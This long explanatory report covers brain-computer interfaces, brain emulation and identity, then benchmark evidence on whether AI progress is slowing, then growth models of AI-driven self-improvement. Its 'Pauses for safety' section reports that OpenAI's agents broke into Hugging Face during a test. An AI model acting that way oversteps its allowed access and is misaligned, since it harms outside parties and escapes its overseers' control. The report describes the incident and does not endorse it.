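Neuralink claims higher speeds. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the company's own figures, which include typing at up to 40 words a minute and no serious adverse effects from the device. Several participants control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits a second, the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse. In October 2026 the company reported moving a decoder from one participant to another with 99 percent of its learned numbers unchanged, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. If other groups can repeat this result, new users may need much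 less training.

The hardware has been less dependable. Some threads slipped out of the brain of Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, leaving 10 to 15 percent of his electrodes working. The second participant had 39 percent working, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says it has since improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 people. Synchron stopped enrolling patients for its second-generation device in 2026 because of a faulty cable between the implant and its electronics, according to *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. Synchron said the fault did not endanger patients.

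Later in November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains unapproved. No design for an implanted brain-computer interface can yet be described as generally safe. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed the published evidence on all such devices and found that the studies had small, sometimes overlapping groups of patients and incomplete long-term monitoring.

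These are very large gains for someone who cannot move. They are little evidence that humans and machines will merge, because even on Neuralink's figures the best users have only caught up with a hand on a mouse, which a healthy person already has. The devices also mostly read from the brain. Cochlear implants work in the other direction, sending sound signals to the auditory nerve, but no device can put an idea or a memory into someone's head. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe. Healthy people would then have a reason to accept brain surgery only if the implant gave them something a phone does not.

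### Ultrasound and engineered proteins

Merge Labs wants to avoid the surgery needed to implant electrodes and to reach far more of the brain than they do. A thousand electrodes that each picked up ten neurons would cover about one in nine million of the brain's neurons.

Ultrasound can reach deeper because sound passes through tissue. When neurons become active, more blood flows to them, and the moving red blood cells change the returning echo. A computer can use these changes to locate the activity. Zhang (2026) reports a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*. But blood responds slowly, so the picture lags one to two seconds behind the neurons. The method may still be good enough to detect a mood or an intention, but it is far too slow to follow speech sound by sound.

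Merge Labs hopes to avoid the delay by using proteins inside neurons to change how the cells reflect ultrasound, so the device would detect their activity more directly. Delivering the proteins would probably require gene therapy. According to Core Memory, no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars to make. The first device might also have to sit under the skull, on the membrane around the brain.

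Sending signals in would require something similar. In *sonogenetics*, researchers modify chosen neurons to respond to ultrasound. The synthetic biologist Logan Thrasher Collins told Neurotech Reports, in *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms*, that the timing depends on how fast the pressure-sensitive proteins react. Unmodified brains also respond to ultrasound, but only coarsely. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 minutes of stimulation reduced drug cravings in people with opioid addiction for up to 90 days, an effect much less specific than sharing thoughts with a computer would require.

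The human evidence is at an early stage. Rabut and colleagues showed in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2024 that ultrasound could detect brain activity in one man through a transparent plate that had replaced part of his skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (June 2026) presents what the company calls the most detailed image yet of blood vessels in a living human brain taken through an intact skull, though this does not yet amount to reading thoughts. Merge Labs has raised $252 million, but Blania expects the work to take many years. *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, in Il Sole 24 Ore, cites a report in *Nature* that the technology is still decades away.

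### Living neurons as computer parts

Some laboratories work in the other direction, putting living neurons into computers. At the Australian company Cortical Labs, Kagan and colleagues (2022) grew about 800,000 human and mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. Electrical pulses signalled the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable pulse when they hit the ball and random noise when they missed. Within minutes the rallies grew longer, which fits a theory that neurons adjust to make their surroundings more predictable.

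The journal *Neuron* published the experiment after peer review. Other neuroscientists objected in the same journal to the word "sentience" in the paper's title, because a slight improvement at Pong is weak evidence of any experience. In 2025 Cortical Labs began selling a computer that contains living neurons for about $35,000. The company says the cells can survive for up to six months.

Other groups use organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Cai and colleagues (2023) sent recordings of eight speakers into an organoid as electrical pulses and trained an ordinary program to identify the speaker from the tissue's response. Accuracy rose from 51 to 78 percent during training. Ordinary software identifies speakers more accurately, so researchers are interested mainly in how little energy neurons use.

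If computers built partly from biological cells ever became powerful, the cells would do some of the thinking, but no existing person would be part of the system. Such computers would blur the line between biology and machinery without giving humans any control over the future.

### Whole brain emulation

Kurzweil's more radical route is to run a copy of a particular brain on a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software would trace every neuron through the slices and find the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals, producing a wiring diagram called a *connectome*. Researchers would then give each neuron and synapse a suitable electrical behaviour and run the simulation.

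Scientists have mapped the complete wiring of some small animals' brains. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 523 million synapses. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1.4 million gigabytes. All three studies passed peer review. A whole human brain has roughly 1.2 million times the volume of the human sample, so imaging it at the same detail would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes of data.

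Researchers can predict some of a fly's behavior from little more than its brain's wiring diagram, or connectome. Shiu and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron in a fly connectome the same simple rule, to add up its inputs and fire past a threshold. When they stimulated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model activated the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube, and tests on real flies confirmed most of the model's predictions. In a March 2026 company demonstration, Eon Systems showed a model of this kind driving a simulated fly's body. The body had its own movement controllers, so the video doesn't show how much the brain model contributed.

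In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model combined data from many animals to represent a typical mouse. An upload has to reproduce one individual, including the memories stored in its synapses, and images of dead tissue do not directly show how strong each synapse was or how chemical signals were changing it. Researchers published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does.

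Nobody can therefore sensibly predict when human emulation will arrive. It may also come too late to serve as a defence, because AI developers do not need to copy a brain to build a capable machine.

### A new kind of individual

Some biologists think merger might happen without implants or scans. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry pointed out that evolution has several times combined separate organisms into a larger one. After such a transition, parts that could once reproduce alone can reproduce only as part of the whole. The ancestors of mitochondria, which supply energy in human cells, were free-living bacteria that came to live inside another cell well over a billion years ago. The descendants of the bacteria and of the host cell could then no longer live without each other.

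Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 whether humans and AI could merge. They suggest that as people depend more on AI for decisions and AI depends on people for electricity and repairs, natural selection might begin to act on the two as a unit. For this to happen, human-AI groups would have to differ from one another, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer successor groups because of them.

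Dependence alone does not meet those conditions. Farmers and wheat have depended on each other for thousands of years without becoming one organism. Parents do not pass an AI model to their children the way mothers pass on mitochondria, and companies can copy a model without anybody having a child. Rainey and Hochberg offer their idea as a possibility, and present evidence suggests that people and AI are becoming more dependent on each other but still reproduce separately.

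The analogy is also less comforting than it first appears, because mitochondria have survived in enormous numbers but lost nearly all their independence. Human mitochondria retain 37 of the thousands of genes their ancestors probably had, and the cell's nucleus now controls most of what they do. If humans took the place of the mitochondria, such a merger would be a form of displacement.

### Minds that already include their tools

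The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that people's minds already reach beyond their skulls. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers proposed that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that would count as thinking inside the head. The notebook qualifies because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains.

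Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied to Clark and Chalmers that a close connection to thinking does not make a tool part of it, even if the tool affects thinking at every moment. Clark has kept to his view. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argued that humans have always been hybrid thinkers who build outside resources into how they solve problems.

If he is right, Musk's remark about phones is close to literally true, and merger needs no surgery. But Otto's notebook contains only what Otto chose to write in it, whereas an AI system produces new judgments, and its developer can change it from one day to the next. If users trusted an AI system as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook, it would be a better candidate for part of their minds, but its developer would also have more influence over those minds.

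### Whether the person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that even if a full merger became possible, someone who accepted it might die in the process. Enthusiasts for uploading usually hold that a person is a pattern of information, which could run on silicon as well as on neurons. Schneider responds by imagining a machine that scans a woman's brain without harming it and runs a copy. Two beings then have the same pattern, but they cannot both be her, since they are in different places and soon have different thoughts. The natural conclusion is that she is still the original. Destroying her brain during the scan would not turn the copy into her.

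Schneider adds that nobody knows whether silicon can support consciousness. Replacing neurons with chips a few at a time might therefore make the patient's experience fade while they kept saying that everything was fine.

Nicholas Agar turned this uncertainty into a wager in *Humanity's End* (2010). Put in symbols, let *p* be the chance that an upload is conscious and really is the same person, *U* the value of an uploaded life and *B* the value of continuing a biological one. If a failed upload is worth nothing to the person who chose it, uploading makes sense only when

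p × U > B

With *p* at 70 percent, the uploaded life has to be worth at least 43 percent more than the biological one. Agar thinks uploading would rarely be worth the risk, because a society able to upload people could probably also give them long and healthy biological lives. Kurzweil would say that a millionfold gain in intelligence makes *U* enormous. Agar doubts that capacities so far beyond human ones would be worth that much by the values of the person choosing.

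Chalmers gives the best reply to Schneider's copying case. In his 2010 paper on superintelligence, he imagined replacing a brain one per cent at a time, over months, with parts that did the same job. The person does not seem to end at any step, and there is never a second person who could claim to be the original. He also thinks it implausible that experience could fade away without the patient noticing. Schneider can accept that no single step looks fatal and still deny that many such steps are safe, just as a man can go bald even though no single lost hair makes him bald.

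Derek Parfit suggested instead, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that strict identity is not what people should care about. On his view, having the right psychological connections to someone in the future is about as good as survival, whether or not that person is the same individual. This view fits uploads better than Kurzweil's millionfold mind. An exact copy remembers its original's life and shares her aims, but a mind in which her brain supplied one part in a million might keep her memories as a small archive and want quite different things.

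## Whether AI progress has slowed so far

If AI were hitting a capability wall, scores on a wide range of tests would flatten even as developers kept adding computing power. Critics have reported a wall at least three times since 2022, and enough time has passed to check those reports against later results.

### Earlier reports of a wall

Marcus claimed that deep learning was hitting a wall in March 2022, less than nine months before ChatGPT was released. He has since said that he meant problems such as unreliability and invented facts, which bigger models still have, but he didn't name a test score that later models would fail to reach.

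A better-supported report of a slowdown came in November 2024, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its developer service within five months. The report was right about a slowdown in one method, but another was already replacing it. OpenAI had released the first of its o1 reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, climbed by 14 points a year from then on, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way.

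GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, only three points more than OpenAI's o3 had scored in April. That is a pace of about 9 points a year, so reviewers who compared GPT-5 with the previous model had reason to be disappointed. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154 by November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the best score a year later was 174.

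### Epoch's index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. Any single benchmark soon becomes too easy, so Epoch fits one formula to more than fifty of them:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they share no benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

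Globaia, a group that charts global trends, reports that the frontier (the best score so far) rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The last 24 points came in the 15 months after GPT-5, a rate of about 19 a year. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have reached about 167. The faster pace may not last, because Globaia describes a jump in November that could be a one-off. OpenAI's own version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT.

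Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which can shift old scores by a few points. Its 90 percent interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4. The index is therefore precise enough to rule out a halt in progress since 2024, but not to show whether progress was faster in 2026 than in 2025.

METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying that question. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.

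Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish answered that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's reply that the report "is missing too much".

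Part of the rise may also be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. METR acknowledges that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. These disputes are about how much progress sped up, and even the lowest estimate, 1.1, is not a slowdown.

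### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can finish. Its researchers give people with the relevant skills a set of tasks, mostly in software, and time them. They then run each model about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fit a curve:

probability of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, METR's figures were about 12 hours at 50 percent and 70 minutes at 80 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these are the times people need to do the tasks, not how long the model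 runs.

The 50 percent horizon was about two seconds in 2019 and roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia. The later figure is uncertain because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was then using. METR (2026) had already added longer tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new results fell within the old margins of error. Using the revised estimates, an online essay also titled *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets.

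That slowdown had not arrived by late 2026. METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, again about tenfold a year. The new tasks are so long that METR had to rely partly on estimates of how long people would take, so the latest horizons are less certain than the early ones.

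Much of this growth depends on models working at length. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do when they must answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. On 43 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. If the gains from longer reasoning ran out, progress might fall back to something like that rate, which would be a severe slowdown but not a capability wall.

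### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

The ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. On the original version, the best score rose from 18 to 98.5 percent, according to Globaia. When the harder ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, leading models scored in the low single digits. Within a year, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77 percent.

ARC-AGI-3, a March 2026 test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI systems into small games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. In the foundation's testing, the best model scored 0.5 percent at launch, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and keeps track of what has happened. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used memory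 features designed by OpenAI. Comparing that figure with July's 30 percent would credit the model with gains that came from the harness.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the only one that no AI system had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Epoch had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, which may have caused some of the early failures. But even if 42 percent of Tier 4 problems were faulty and unsolvable, the early score would have been only about 9 percent on the sound ones.

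A saturated benchmark can no longer show whether progress continues. In Epoch's formula, a model with α(C − D) = 4 scores 98.2 percent, and doubling the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty raises the score only to 99.97 percent. Scores would therefore stay almost flat whether developers had stopped improving their models or had built far better ones. Near zero, too, a large gain in capability barely raises the score, so the first results on ARC-AGI-3 were not evidence of a capability wall. Models can be compared well only on tests they partly pass, so researchers have to keep writing new tests as models improve.

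### Reliability and open-ended work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, makes the best case that the charts mislead. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google released on the tasks their staff give to AI agents. At 80 percent success, he found a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those estimates implied.

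Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who may not know the code in question, while an expert might work up to ten times faster. Real requests are also vaguer than benchmark tasks, and the 80 percent figure is very sensitive to this. If one request in five were impossible to carry out as written, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80 percent on tasks of any length. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for broken tools, but nobody knows exactly how common these problems are.

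OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, agents' unaided success rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

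AI systems have done worse at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that AI systems struggle to improve at a complex board game by playing it, which suggests that they learn poorly from experience.

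These results fit the idea that training works best where a program can check the answer. But they show low skill at only one date, whereas a capability wall would keep it low through several generations of models. METR's tests of judgment are too new to show a trend.

### Costs and returns

Progress has been steady partly because the computing power used for training has grown rapidly. Globaia reports that it has increased about fivefold a year since 2020 for the largest training runs. If all the progress since late 2024 came from that growth, each doubling of compute added about six points on Epoch's index. The true figure is probably lower, since methods improved too. The straight line on the chart therefore depends on the exponentially growing inputs that Ord warned about.

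Using the models is also getting more expensive. At OpenAI's list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September, and the top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth a day. But the price of a given level of ability has fallen very quickly. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, an early version of o3 scored 88 percent on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024 at an estimated $4,500 a task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent in 2026 at 52 cents a task.

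AI companies' revenue has grown quickly, but their customers have seen less financial benefit. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. In an August 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit from AI, no more than a year earlier, although many more large firms were using agents widely.

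Flat profits are a reason to expect investment to slow, and progress to slow later as a result. They are weak evidence about the models' capabilities, because a firm that buys a capable system may take years to reorganise its work around it.

### Pauses for safety

Some delays in 2026 were deliberate pauses, not the result of technical limits. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed.

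Such decisions can make public scores flatten while the technology keeps improving. The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Anyone who takes a few quiet months as evidence of a capability wall first has to check that developers were not holding models back.

### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about when AI will match or exceed people in general, partly because they are predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The website Metaculus pools its users' forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published its latest forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

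| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests that includes a school exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
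| Metaculus, first general AI | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI outdoes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

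The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts substantially within months. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons are a weak basis for such dates, since nobody knows how long a horizon an automated programmer would need. Three months later, the whole team moved its dates to 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic. Their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they inferred from the report.

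That is a big change to base mainly on one redacted study of one company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and worries that some people are overreacting. The Forecasting Research Institute, however, has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

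Among these forecasters, even those who expect the slowest progress think a delay is more likely than a permanent wall. The median member of the institute's expert panel gives an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that general AI exists.

### What would count as a wall

A year without progress would leave the top score on Epoch's index 14 points below its trend, about twice the width of the interval for Gemini 3 Pro. That would be hard to dismiss as noise, but it would not be enough on its own to show a lasting slowdown, because GPT-4 held the top score for a record stretch and top scores then began to rise faster. Two years without progress would be much stronger evidence, provided that computing power kept growing, the benchmarks were still hard enough to register improvement, and developers were not withholding their best models.

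Evidence from inside the laboratories would help show what had failed. If more compute no longer reduced pretraining loss, and longer reasoning and reinforcement learning no longer improved the models either, the current approach would have reached its limit. Researchers found another approach when Orion disappointed, and the longer they went without finding one again, the stronger the case would be for a wall rather than a delay.

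AI could also stall at judgment while it keeps improving at work that programs can check. METR's new tasks are one way to test this. If, several model generations from now, METR's staff still reject every test that models design while scores in coding and mathematics keep rising, the sceptics will have good evidence of a partial wall. Such a wall would matter most in choosing which research to pursue, where a mistake can take months to discover.

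## Whether AI research by AI can outrun diminishing returns

Developers have kept AI improving steadily by increasing their chips, money and staff several-fold each year. When that growth slows, progress will slow too, unless AI systems take over the research and get better at it quickly enough to make up the difference. A slowdown might last only a few years if AI systems can do this, but it could last for decades if they cannot.

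### The growth model

Most attempts to answer the question adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when a program needs half as much computing power to do the same work. Let E be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 0.6, twice the effort speeds up research by a factor of only about 1.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, the same team's rate of progress falls by about 29 percent each time A doubles.

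Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever A doubles, the company can run twice as many of them, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is more than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases, both starting with a six-month doubling.

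| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.35, β = 0.5 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 17 months |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 5.6 years | 32 years |

With r at 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that A becomes infinite after about seven and a half years, which only means that the model must stop applying before then. With r at 0.7, progress keeps slowing but never stops, so even an r below 1 does not produce a capability wall in the model.

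Ord points out that A measures how efficiently AI systems run, not how intelligent they are, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. He thinks the model may understate what could happen, since the systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the best-known philosophical case against an intelligence explosion, disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not enough. World population growth also accelerated for a long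 time. A famous 1960 model extended that trend to an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad's main evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip-makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, only by putting far more people and money into research. Thorstad adds that a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He argues that machines will face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems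 themselves, whoever works on them.

This is good evidence that β is above zero, but the growth model already assumes that. It doesn't show that r is below 1, and the figures for chips suggest the opposite. If productivity fell eighteen-fold while the pace of progress stayed the same, research effort must have risen eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. The industry got about five doublings of output from each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. If every improvement in chips had added proportionally to the effort of improving them, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting much harder to find. (It would still have needed new factories costing billions of dollars, which researchers cannot replace by thinking faster.)

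Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If developers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to AI training in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If two necessary steps each use half the computing power, eliminating the computing needed for one only halves the total. They expect AI to help much more with some parts of training than with others, which would produce growth spurts that end when the parts it helps less use most of the computing power.

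Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows far more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess and Go programs. But this comparison depends on the scale. As Ord explains, a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Every extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. The programs have therefore improved linearly in rating and exponentially in their odds of winning, and nobody has shown which scale better represents intelligence.

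Chalmers argued for an intelligence explosion on the grounds that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. To support this, he compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern will hold through many rounds of improvement. He is right, and later defenders of the idea have relied on data instead.

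### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that its developer could afterwards use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expect this number to reach many millions within a few years. The first automated researchers, they allow, might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But better software would soon reduce that time. They roughly estimate that software efficiency could go from doubling every six months to doubling every month or two.

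Progress could speed up that much once and then fade. Whether it would keep accelerating depends on r, which can be estimated from past growth rates. When A grows at a steady rate, effort must be rising just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of new ideas. By the formula, r then equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E, or the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

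The result depends heavily on how one measures software progress. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates by Hans Gundlach, Anson Ho, Parker Whitfill and others. The table combines each estimate with their assumption that research effort has roughly tripled each year, which they base on the growth of both staff and chips.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
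| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All methods | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Eth and Davidson | Training and running models | 4-fold | 1.3 |
| Ho, 2026 | All methods | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The eight-month doubling time that Ho and colleagues found has a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. If effort triples each year, that interval corresponds to values of r from 1.5 down to 0.5, so even this single estimate is too uncertain to show whether AI research can outrun diminishing returns.

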